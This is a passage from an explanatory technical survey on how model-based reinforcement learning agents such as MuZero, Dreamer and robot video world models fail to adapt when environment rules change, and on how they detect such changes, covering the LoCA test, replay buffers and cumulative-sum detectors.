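| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly always survived in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, they scored well above the previous best of 820 in the real game, although their scores varied a lot from game to game.

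The low-temperature results don't quite show a controller searching for errors. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does, because firing is never the most likely next event. Any controller gets a nearly perfect score, so training doesn't favor one that can dodge. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation because the controller had to find particular movements.

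The model gap is smallest at a temperature of 1.30, but the controller trained at 1.15 did much better in the real game. Finding the better temperature requires testing in the real game, and a temperature that worked under the old rules may not work under new ones.

### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

Later methods mostly try to keep the planner where the model is reliable. One way is to simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from situations the agent has been in, so that errors have less time to build up. Luo and colleagues report that some methods keep simulated sequences under about ten steps for this reason.

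*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead an agent can safely look. Suppose the designer accepts a reversal, where the model and the environment rank two plans in opposite orders, only if the plans differ by at most 1 point in at least one of the two. With ε at 0.01, any reversal is guaranteed to meet this condition up to an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of about 15 steps. If a rule change makes the model completely wrong about one transition, the guarantee shrinks to 2 steps. Short rollouts rely on each step being nearly right, but a changed rule can make the first step wrong. The agent must also estimate the value of everything beyond the last imagined step, usually with a network trained under the old rules.

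Another approach is to train several models and see where they disagree. The group is called an ensemble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the disagreement for a state and action as the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction:

u(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where K is the number of models, fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the mean. If three models predict that a ball will land at 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 5 and the disagreement is 2/3. The models start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data. They should therefore agree where the data is plentiful and differ where it is thin.

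The planner can then penalize plans on which the models disagree. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes two widely used versions. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward, so a plan with a predicted return of 12 and a total penalty of 4 ranks below one with a return of 10 and a penalty of 1. MOReL ends the imagined episode in a low-reward state as soon as the plan leaves the region where the models agree.

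These penalties work only if uncertainty is high wherever the model is badly overoptimistic. *RENEW* (2026) describes this as largely true in practice, even though some exploitation is unavoidable in theory. The assumption is reasonable when the errors come from missing data. However, the penalties also make the agent avoid unfamiliar plans that happen to be good, so it could miss a shortcut opened by a new rule.

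### Why models can agree and still be wrong

If five models learn ordinary tic-tac-toe from thousands of finished games, they will all score three in a row as a win. When the game switches to misère, where three in a row loses, all five are wrong, but their disagreement is still zero. They were trained on plenty of data about the position, all of it from games played under the old rules.

Khan and Šiljak tested this on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Their world model, DINO-WM, uses a fixed network to turn camera images into features, then predicts the next features from the last three frames and the action. They trained an ensemble of three predictors and compared 200 runs in which the environment changed partway through with otherwise identical runs in which it stayed the same.

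When the floor became slippery, the error in the predicted position of the block rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of slippery runs. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times the normal level, came from a change in lighting that did not affect the physics.

Under the old rules, disagreement gave some indication of the actual error. One step ahead, its rank correlation with that error was 0.56, where 1 would mean it ordered the predictions perfectly from best to worst. But the correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 imagined steps, and a planner needs the estimate for imagined steps.

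The slippery floor is visible only in how the block moves, so the researchers checked whether the predictors used that motion. They replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of movement. On the slippery floor, this slightly reduced the original DINO-WM model's prediction error, by about 2.5%. Training had not required the model to use motion, because in the training data the block moved only while the pusher touched it, and friction was always the same.

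Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem, because the models' predictions will not differ if none of them uses the evidence. Training with several levels of friction would probably help with slippery floors, but the next change may involve something else that was constant in training. Khan and Šiljak tested only one task, and their ensemble was small and trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model. The result about motion is more secure because it also held for the original model.

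During planning, an imagined rollout contains only the model's own predictions, so a change that has not yet affected the agent's observations cannot affect the disagreement. However, the error between the model's predictions and what actually happened did rise on the slippery floor in this experiment.

### Video models as simulators for robots

Many recent world models take a camera image and a series of commands to a robot, and generate video of what should happen next. Developers want to use them to test and train robot policies without tying up real robots, so any bias toward predicting success is a serious fault.

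Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term "optimism bias" for this fault, in which the model's video shows the task succeeding although the commands should make it fail. They found it across the 12 model configurations they tested. They suggest that it comes from training mostly on successful demonstrations, from which a model can learn that objects end up where they should whatever the robot does.

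In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 335 episodes of robots and human hands doing tasks such as picking fruit and hanging towels. They then gave seven models the same starting images and actions, and compared the generated videos with the recordings. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes failed. In one example, the real gripper closes without the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

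The models showed the robot much more accurately than its effects on objects. On a scale where 100 is best, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. GE-Sim 2.0, the strongest model overall on the AgiBot robot, scored 72.5 for the correct physical outcome in the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole episodes of about two minutes. These scores cover every kind of wrong outcome, so they don't measure how often a model shows a failure as a success.

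Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often world models predict success for robot actions that fail. They altered successful action sequences, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran the altered versions in a conventional simulator to see which failed. Cosmos Policy, a model that also predicts how well a task will go, gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5. Given one successful and one failing sequence, it ranked the successful one higher only about half the time, no better than chance. In tests with a real robot arm, a video model further trained only on successes produced predictions closer to a success than to a failure for 27 of 30 failing sequences.

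Further training on the altered sequences, with their real outcomes, reduced the figure from 79% to 30% in one run and to an average of 38% over four runs. The model also became better at ranking successes above failures, but it rejected more of the successful sequences. Adding the same number of ordinary failures helped far less. The models apparently needed examples in which different actions from the same starting point led to different results.

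A low rate of false successes does not by itself make a model accurate. On another set of tasks, the same model gave only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5, but it also gave more than 99% of successes a value of 0.5 or less.

Video models also tend to miss when a change in the scene will make a robot fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes in an object's position, orientation or size that sharply reduced a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. They then ran the same policies inside seven video models. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate. These tests used unfamiliar setups but kept the physics the same, so they are presumably easier for a model than a changed rule.

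A policy trained inside such a model can learn to rely on the false successes. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several comparison runs, robot policies drifted toward actions that made little sense in reality but earned high reward in the video model. Their scores in the model rose while their real success rate fell. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to limit this by scoring how badly each stretch of video is hallucinated and giving the worst stretches less influence on training. Its weakness, as with an uncertainty penalty, is that it depends on recognising the errors.

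### Retraining in a frozen model of Pong

An agent can play a game well even if its world model copies the game poorly. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn a model and a policy together. They then froze each model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. Pong scores can range from −21 to 21.

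| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The models looked convincing when the original policies played in them. When Lu and colleagues connected the models to a controller trained in the real game, balls disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly. The original policies had kept play within the part of the game that the models had learned to predict, and a new policy starts outside it.

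Low scores in the real game do not prove that the new policies exploited these errors, because a policy could also fail if the model was too inaccurate to learn from. Lu and colleagues used one training run per agent, but they found the same pattern beyond Pong. For each of the four agents, the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games tested.

The ball covers very little of the screen, so a model can omit it and still predict nearly all of the image correctly. Weighting errors around the ball more heavily when training the models improved the policies trained in four of the five by 5.8 to 12 points, but all of them still lost on average.

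The researchers suggest that the original agents succeed because they keep collecting real experience. When the policy finds an error in the model, the next round of real games can correct it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no clear trend. Real experience seems to protect some agents from errors in their own models, but after a rule change it can do so only if the new observations change the model and the plans based on it.

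## Why evidence of a changed rule fails to reach the plan

An agent can observe the effects of a changed rule many times and still follow a plan that depends on the old one. It may miss a shortcut because it never tries that route, but in most of the experiments below the agent has all the evidence it needs. Either the new observations don't correct its model, or the corrected model doesn't change its plan.

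### A test adapted from neuroscience

Researchers study this with the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which van Seijen and colleagues based on experiments with humans and animals. Neuroscientists distinguish habit, which repeats whatever led to reward before, from planning, which works out what each action would lead to. In a 2011 experiment by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, people made a first choice that usually led to one second choice but occasionally to another. If the less likely second choice ends in a reward, a person acting from habit tends to repeat the first choice, while a person who plans with a model of the task switches to the option that usually leads to that second choice.

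The LoCA test gives an artificial agent a similar problem. The environment has an exit at each end. Exit 1 pays 4, exit 2 pays 2, and nothing else pays anything. A one-way zone surrounds exit 1, and an agent that enters it can leave only through that exit. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains in the whole environment until it has stopped improving.
2. The reward at exit 1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the one-way zone, so it sees the new reward repeatedly but visits nowhere else.
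3. The agent can start anywhere again and continues training, with exit 1 still paying 1. Researchers regularly pause the training and test the agent from places roughly midway between the exits.

Suppose γ is 0.97 and the agent starts 12 steps from either exit. A reward 12 steps away is multiplied by 0.97¹², or about 0.69. With the old plan, the agent goes to exit 1, expecting 2.78 but receiving 0.69. With the right plan, it goes to exit 2 and receives 1.39. The old plan therefore has a model gap of about 2.1 and a policy loss of about 0.7.

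The agent needs no new information about exit 2, because it learned the way there in phase 1, and phase 2 shows that exit 1 has become the worse choice. But it has to change direction almost everywhere on the grid. With this discount factor, an exit that gives twice the reward is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away, and the grid in the original experiments measured only 25 squares by 4.

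The original score, LoCA regret, measures how much training the agent still needs in phase 3. Let fᵢ be the fraction of episodes in the i-th test in which the agent reaches exit 2 within a time limit, and let Δ be the number of training steps between tests. Then

LoCA regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) Δ.

If the tests are 500 steps apart and the agent reaches exit 2 in none of the episodes in the first test, half in the second and all of them after that, its regret is 750. A regret of 0 means the agent headed for exit 2 from the start of phase 3.

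The table compares this score with the regret of agents that learned the changed task without the first two phases. The agents with full planning kept a table of transitions and rewards and recomputed the best policy after every step. Sarsa and Q-learning have no model and learn the value of each action directly from experience.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
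| Full planning, a tenth of the learning rate | 78,790 | 0 |
| Full planning, irrelevant detail added to each state | 32,980 | 0 |
| Same model, one value update per step | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Sarsa | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |

A low learning rate made the full planner more than ten times slower to learn from scratch, but its LoCA regret stayed at 0. The test therefore distinguishes agents that use a model well from agents that merely learn fast.

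### Why the score became a yes-or-no test

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue that only a score of 0 has a clear meaning. Higher scores depend on how fast the agent learns in phase 3, when it can explore the whole environment again. Almost any learning agent, with or without a model, improves in that phase, and better exploration can speed this up. The score also depends on the time limit and on where the test episodes start. If moves sometimes have random effects, even a perfect agent can end up at the wrong exit, so its score may not be 0.

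The revised evaluation replaces the score with a yes-or-no test based on average return from starting points across the whole environment. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in phase 1, and again in phase 2 while it trains only inside the one-way zone. It fails if it does so only in phase 1. If it never masters phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 is now optional, but it can rule out simpler explanations for a failure, such as a learning rate that has shrunk too far for the agent to learn anything new.

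Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) stress in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that LoCA is a diagnostic tool, not a benchmark. It tests whether an agent that observes a change in one place adjusts its behavior elsewhere, but it does not test other important abilities, such as exploration.

### Old values in places the agent no longer visits

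Wan and colleagues compared three agents on the grid, where 25% of moves now went in a random direction. All three had a learned model and did about equally well in phase 1. Each agent stored a value V(s) for every square, its estimate of the return from there. After each move, it used its model to update the value of one square. Two of the agents used this rule:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

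where r̂ and p̂ are the model's predicted reward and transition probabilities, and the sum runs over possible next squares.

The agent that updated a randomly chosen square passed the test, while the one that updated the square it was standing on failed. The failing agent's model had learned that exit 1 now gives a reward of 1, but the agent never left the zone in phase 2, so every square outside kept its old value. In the example with 12 steps to either exit, the starting square would still have a value of 2.78.

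The failing agent mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so it earned less than even Sarsa, which still walked to exit 1 and collected the reward of 1. The failing agent probably approached the edge of the zone because the old values outside were high, then turned back because the new values inside were low.

### How MuZero keeps old values

Wan and colleagues think MuZero's results have a similar cause. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which uses three networks. The first turns the agent's observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and the policy prior, which gives a probability for each action.

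Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences inside its model, guided by the prior. It uses the value network to evaluate the position at the end of each sequence, then favours the action that the search explored most often.

To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of past experience and runs its model through the same actions. It adjusts the predicted rewards toward the real ones and the policy prior toward the choices that the search made. It adjusts the value of each state toward

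r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv,

where the r's are the rewards that followed and v is the search's estimate of the value n steps later.

According to Wan and colleagues, MuZero stores its value estimate v in the replay buffer when it acts and reuses it in later training. In phase 2 it acts only inside the one-way zone, so the stored estimates for states outside the zone stay the same, and MuZero keeps training its value network on them. MuZero's reanalyse procedure, which repeats the search on old experience with the latest networks, could help spread evidence of the changed rule, but the formula for the training targets would still include old rewards from the buffer.

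In 2020, Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak motor must get a cart up a hill. The agent could reach exit 1 at the top of the hill, or exit 2 by coming nearly to rest at the bottom. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, which has no model, so MuZero adapted faster but not fully. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference.

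### Predictions that assume the old policy

The third agent on the grid also updated randomly chosen squares, but it failed because its model predicted the agent's position two moves ahead from the current square and the next action. The model did not take the second action as input, so it learned where the agent usually ended up under its policy at the time.

By the end of phase 1, that policy nearly always moved toward exit 1. If the agent stepped toward exit 2, its next move usually took it back. The model therefore learned that a step toward exit 2 leads back to the starting square. This was true under the old policy, but the prediction leaves out the route the agent now needs. The model cannot correct it in phase 2 because the agent never visits the squares toward exit 2.

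Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same problem with models that predict one, two or five steps ahead.

| Model predicts | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting further ahead helped the agents learn a single task but made them much worse at adapting. The agent with the five-step model gained nothing from its earlier training. A one-step model avoids the problem because a planner can chain its predictions for any sequence of actions, including ones the old policy would never have chosen.

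### Old data and forgetting in PlaNet and Dreamer

PlaNet and Dreamer both compress images into a hidden state and train a model to predict the next hidden state and the reward. PlaNet plans before each move by generating many action sequences, scoring them in the model and generating new ones similar to the best. Dreamer instead trains a policy and a value network on imagined experience. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes how each imagined sequence starts from a state in the replay buffer, with the policy choosing the actions.

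Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the latest version of Dreamer at the time, on a simulated arm with two joints. The agent had to hold the tip of the arm on one of two targets in opposite corners. The targets gave the same rewards as the two exits, and target 1 had a one-way zone around it. In one setup, the researchers kept all the old data. In the other, they cleared the replay buffer when the phase changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed in both setups.

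When the old data stayed in the buffer, DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the reward at target 1, which had dropped from 4 to 1. The buffer already held a million steps from phase 1, and phase 2 added 500,000. A model trained on both old and new rewards tends to predict something in between. If it predicts their average, target 1 looks better than target 2, whose reward is 2, until two-thirds of the data about target 1 is new (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2). DreamerV2 kept choosing the worse target even after much longer training in phase 3, when it could reach both.

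Clearing the buffer fixed the prediction for target 1 but ruined the predictions everywhere else. Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned once they stop training on it, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. All the new data came from inside the one-way zone, so DreamerV2 forgot the rewards outside it. DreamerV2's imagined sequences also start from states in the buffer, so its policy presumably got little training outside the zone either.

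For agents like these, a large replay buffer keeps outdated experience that interferes with new experience, while a small or empty one loses experience that is still correct. Wan and colleagues varied the buffer size for a simpler neural agent in Mountain Car, and the agent adapted poorly even with the best setting.

A linear agent did pass the test in Mountain Car. Each observation changed its predictions for only a few similar states, so it could update its model without replaying old experience to preserve its other predictions. It also planned from a large store of remembered states, so what it learned at exit 1 could change its value estimates across the whole environment. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2 could also adapt when they discarded only the old data near each new observation, which supports the diagnosis.

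Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that random sampling adds to the problem. As the buffer fills with rewards of 1 in phase 2, random batches contain more of them, and the model's predictions shift toward 1 in other places too. They again found that ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed, including in a harder version with noisy rewards and a one-way zone that became slippery in phase 2. The other LoCA experiments changed only the rewards, so they provide less evidence about changed transitions.

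### Later tests of Dreamer

Nobody seems to have published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or its successors. Alver and colleagues mention DreamerV3, but they took their ordinary agents from the 2023 experiments, which used DreamerV2. DreamerV3 is much more capable. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. But it still trains on a replay buffer, and two studies from 2026 show that old data can limit its performance.

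Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV3 to control a simulated walking robot, then permanently halved the strength of the robot's motors. Over the next 90,000 frames, the agent's average return was 177, compared with 936 when nothing changed. The weaker robot may be unable to reach 936 at all, so it is more informative to compare different ways of handling the old data. The researchers did this with a separate set of trained agents:

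| Data available for training | Average return after the change |
|---|---|
| Everything | 220 |
| Only the newest 10,000 steps | 288 |
| A random 10,000 steps from the whole history | 128 |
| Everything since the change | 425 |

The agent did best when the researchers cleared the buffer once, when the rules changed. Keeping a small random sample of old and new data worked less well than keeping everything, so the improvement did not come from the smaller buffer. The old data hurt the agent's performance even though, unlike in LoCA, it could practise the whole task under the new rules.

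How much harm old data does depends on the size of the change and on the agent. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) reports that DreamerV3 with a full buffer did not recover after gravity doubled. Its average return from 30,000 to 90,000 frames after the change was 256, compared with 459 when it discarded most of the old data. When gravity rose by half, it recovered to about 900 without discarding anything, because much of its old experience was still valid. After one of the robot's motors stopped working, another agent, TD-MPC2, still had a return of about 800 with a full buffer, while DreamerV3 had 232.

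Dreamer can adapt well when following its old plan repeatedly exposes it to the change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested DreamerV2 in grid worlds. DreamerV2 adapted faster than both comparison agents when a different key began to open the door. It also adapted fully when harmless lava became dangerous. But when dangerous lava became safe, it never found the shorter route across the lava, although both comparison agents did. It had presumably learned to avoid lava so thoroughly that it rarely or never saw evidence that the lava was now safe.

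### Models that keep only what predicts reward

Dreamer trains its model partly to reconstruct the image, which encourages the model to represent whatever is visible. MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and the policy, and its hidden states don't have to match the real board or screen. Researchers use the idea of value equivalence to explain why this can be enough.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a formal definition. Take a set of policies and a set of value functions. If two models have the same rewards, they are value-equivalent for these sets when, for every state s, every policy π and every value function V in the sets,

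Σ π(a | s) p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here p̂ and p are the transition probabilities in the two models, and the sums run over all actions a and next states s′. The models may predict different next states, as long as those states have the same value on average. A small model can therefore be good enough for planning even if it simulates the environment poorly.

For example, a red door and a blue door might each lead to a prize worth 2. A value-equivalent model can represent the two doors identically without affecting its predicted returns. If the prize behind the red door drops to 1, the model must learn to tell the doors apart before it can predict the lower return, and its training never required that distinction. A model that predicts images would be more likely to represent the colours, though image models can also leave out small details that matter, such as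 the ball in Pong.

The model also has to be correct for policies the agent hasn't followed. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training as an attempt to learn a value-equivalent model. To guarantee that a planner finds the best policy, such a model must predict the right values for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. But MuZero trains only on experience from policies it has followed, and after a rule change, the best policy may be one it has never tried.

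In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately MuZero's model predicts the returns of unfamiliar policies. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For each sequence of actions, they compared the return the model predicted with the return the actions would actually produce.

Even for MuZero's own policy, the model's predictions were accurate only over short horizons, and the errors grew as the horizon approached the 5 or 10 steps used in training. Across all possible sequences of four actions, or eight in the pole task, the errors tended to be larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. Searching longer won't help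 MuZero find a better policy if the model doesn't rate it as better.

To test how useful the model is for finding new plans, He and colleagues removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. With the prior restored, planning improved on the prior's choices in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout.

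The prior helps because it keeps the search close to actions that the model predicts well. At each point in the tree, MuZero explores the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated return, p(a) is its prior probability, N is the total number of visits to all actions at that point, n(a) is the number of visits to this action, and c is a factor that changes slowly. If two actions have had the same number of visits, one with a prior of 0.9 gets a bonus 90 times as large as one with a prior of 0.01.

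He et al. kept the rules fixed, but their results suggest why MuZero might adapt slowly when the rules change. The policy prior learned under the old rules may give a low probability to the action that is now best, so the search would rarely explore it, and the model's predictions for it are probably poor.

The Mountain Car experiments fit this explanation. Van Seijen and colleagues mixed random noise into the prior at the start of each search. With a model trained on three-step sequences, raising the share of noise from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced MuZero's LoCA regret from 5,930 to 2,240. At 0.4 the regret rose to 4,350, and at 0.6 or more MuZero no longer learned the right policy. Some noise probably makes the search try actions to which the old prior gives low probability, while too much leads it into sequences that the model predicts badly.

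## How an agent can detect that its model is out of date

DreamerV3 coped best with weakened motors when researchers cleared its replay buffer at the moment the rules changed, which they knew because they had made the change themselves. An agent on its own has to infer when the rules have changed, usually from prediction error, the mismatch between what its world model predicted and what it then observed. When Khan and Šiljak made a simulated floor slippery, prediction error nearly tripled, but disagreement within the ensemble fell.

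### Why a fixed threshold fails during learning

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) adds a simple alarm to trained DreamerV3 agents. The model predicts the next 15 steps, and the alarm later compares these predictions with what happened. It tracks the average error in everything the agent observes and, separately, the average error in reward. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the agent starts retraining.

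An agent needs to track its average error in predicting both rewards and observations. When tic-tac-toe switches to misère, where three in a row loses, only the reward predictions go wrong. In other tasks, rewards come so rarely or so late that errors in the observation predictions appear first.

The alarm detected a weakened joint in a simulated walking figure, weakened leg motors in a simulated four-legged robot, and the transfer of a driving policy from simulation to a real model car. The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car began to slip and spin in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The error for its angular velocity jumped, but the average observation error barely moved because averaging across all the variables mostly hid the jump.

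A detection rule like this works because a fully trained model's errors stay roughly level until something changes, but errors aren't level during training. Suppose the error falls from 10 to 2 as the agent learns, and a rule change then raises it to 6. A fixed threshold of 5 would raise false alarms throughout early training, while a threshold of 11 would miss the change. The error can also rise without a rule change, when an improving policy reaches situations the model has rarely seen.

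### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test looks for errors that stay somewhat higher than usual, not for a single large one. It first expresses each error as z(t), the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its usual mean. It then keeps a running total that starts at 0:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

The alarm goes off when the running total S exceeds the threshold h. Subtracting k at every reading stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. Because S can't fall below 0, a long run of good predictions doesn't delay the alarm when the rules later change.

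With k = 0.5 and h = 8, steady errors have these effects:

| z at every reading | Change in S per reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +2 | Fifth reading, when S reaches 10 |
| 1 | +0.5 | Seventeenth reading, when S reaches 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Never |

An alarm set at three standard deviations would miss all three. A single reading of 6 would set that alarm off, but here it adds only 5.5 to S, which then shrinks by about 0.5 per reading if the errors return to normal.

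Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting k to half the rise the test should detect, which is 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation. Among tests with the same average time between false alarms, this choice detects a rise of that size fastest. Raising h makes false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of real rises.

Yang added this test to DreamerV3 in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, with k = 0.5 and h = 8. Every 100 frames, the test records the model's loss in predicting its next hidden state. To allow for the model's ongoing learning, it compares each reading with a rolling baseline, the mean and standard deviation of 100 earlier readings. The baseline leaves out the most recent readings so that a sudden change doesn't immediately raise it.

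When gravity doubled for a simulated walking robot, the alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames (2 to 10 loss readings) later, and the agent then discarded most of its old experience. There were no earlier false alarms in three runs. The delay implies that the loss averaged very roughly 1.3 to 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline, so this was a large change.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence. If these runs followed the schedule of Yang's other experiments, each had about 400 readings before the change, and all three started from the same trained agent. For independent, normally distributed readings, a standard result guarantees an average of at least e⁸ (about 3,000) readings between false alarms at this setting. A detector that only just met this guarantee would have a good chance of raising none in the three runs' roughly 1,200 readings.

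The rolling baseline also hides slow changes in the rules. Suppose wear in a robot's joints raises the error by one standard deviation every 500 readings. The baseline is centered about 55 readings back, so the latest reading is on average only 0.1 standard deviations above it, well below k. S therefore does not tend to grow, even though after 2,500 readings the error is five standard deviations above where it began. A fixed baseline would catch this drift, but it would also raise false alarms when learning changes the error. Yang did not test gradual changes.

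### Comparing rival models

An agent that has met several sets of rules can ask which of them best explains its latest observations. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a separate predictor and policy for each set. For each rival predictor, the agent keeps a running total

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + log(p_rival / p_current)),

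where p_rival and p_current are the probabilities that the two predictors gave to what actually happened. The agent switches when a rival's total exceeds h.

For example, suppose the current predictor gives a door handle a 90% chance of working and a rival predictor gives it 10%. The rival's total rises by log 9, or about 2.2, each time the handle fails, and falls by the same amount, though never below 0, each time it works. If the 10% figure is correct, the average rise per attempt, D, is about 1.8. Detecting the change takes roughly h/D attempts on average, where h is the detection threshold, so the agent needs about 5 attempts if h is 8 and 57 if h is 100.

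The agent has no predictor yet for completely new rules, so it also compares its current predictor with an imaginary one whose predictions always miss by a fixed number of standard deviations. If the current predictor keeps doing worse than the imaginary one, the agent creates a new predictor.

In theory, the false-alarm rate is at most e⁻ʰ, where h is the test's threshold. Alegre and colleagues set h to 100, which makes the limit about 10⁻⁴³ per step. This assumes that the predictors are correct, but a badly fitted predictor can make another look better even when nothing has changed. The agent therefore doesn't run the test during a warm-up period after each switch to new rules. If the rules can change during every warm-up, no method can be sure of keeping up with them.

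The strict threshold caused little delay in the experiments, because each observation of a simulated robot contains many numbers and can provide a lot of evidence. On a two-legged running robot, the alarm usually went off within a few steps of a change. In one test the rules changed every 25 steps, and the agent earned nearly as much reward as one that knew about each change immediately and already had the best policy for it.

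The agent missed one type of change, the shift between normal and windy conditions. It used the same predictor for both because the wind hardly affected how the robot moved. It lost little reward in the long run by missing this change.

### Surprise as a measure of novelty

Choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large future changes will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tried to avoid this by comparing several of DreamerV2's own estimates. At each step, the model can estimate the current state from its memory of earlier steps, from the new image, from both or from neither. Let D(memory) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the estimate from both sources and the one from memory alone. This is the model's surprise at the new image. D(image)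 and D(neither) are defined in the same way. The alarm goes off when

D(memory) > D(neither) − D(image).

Under familiar rules, the model can predict the state well from memory, and the image alone is also informative. The values might be 1 for memory, 12 for neither and 3 for the image. There is no alarm because 1 is less than 12 − 3 = 9. After a change, the model's predictions from memory are poor, and it also interprets the image less reliably. If the values become 8 for memory, 12 for neither and 7 for the image, the alarm goes off because 8 is more than 12 − 7 = 5.

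The researchers tested this on changed versions of grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, without retraining the agents. They compared it with two detectors that needed tuning. One measures how much the model's predicted image changes once the model has seen the real one. The other, RIQN, uses an ensemble and runs a cumulative-sum test on every observed feature. The table gives the average detection delay in steps for some of the changes. Its last column gives the probability that the surprise score is higher for a random step in the changed environment than for a random step in the normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

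| Change | Surprise | Image comparison | RIQN | Separation by surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stop | 0.01 or less | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Seaquest: altered gravity | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 | 0.95 |
| Walker: lower friction | 17.3 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 0.96 |
| Pole balancing: stronger damping | 25.0 | 94.5 | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped: stronger damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 | 0.51 |

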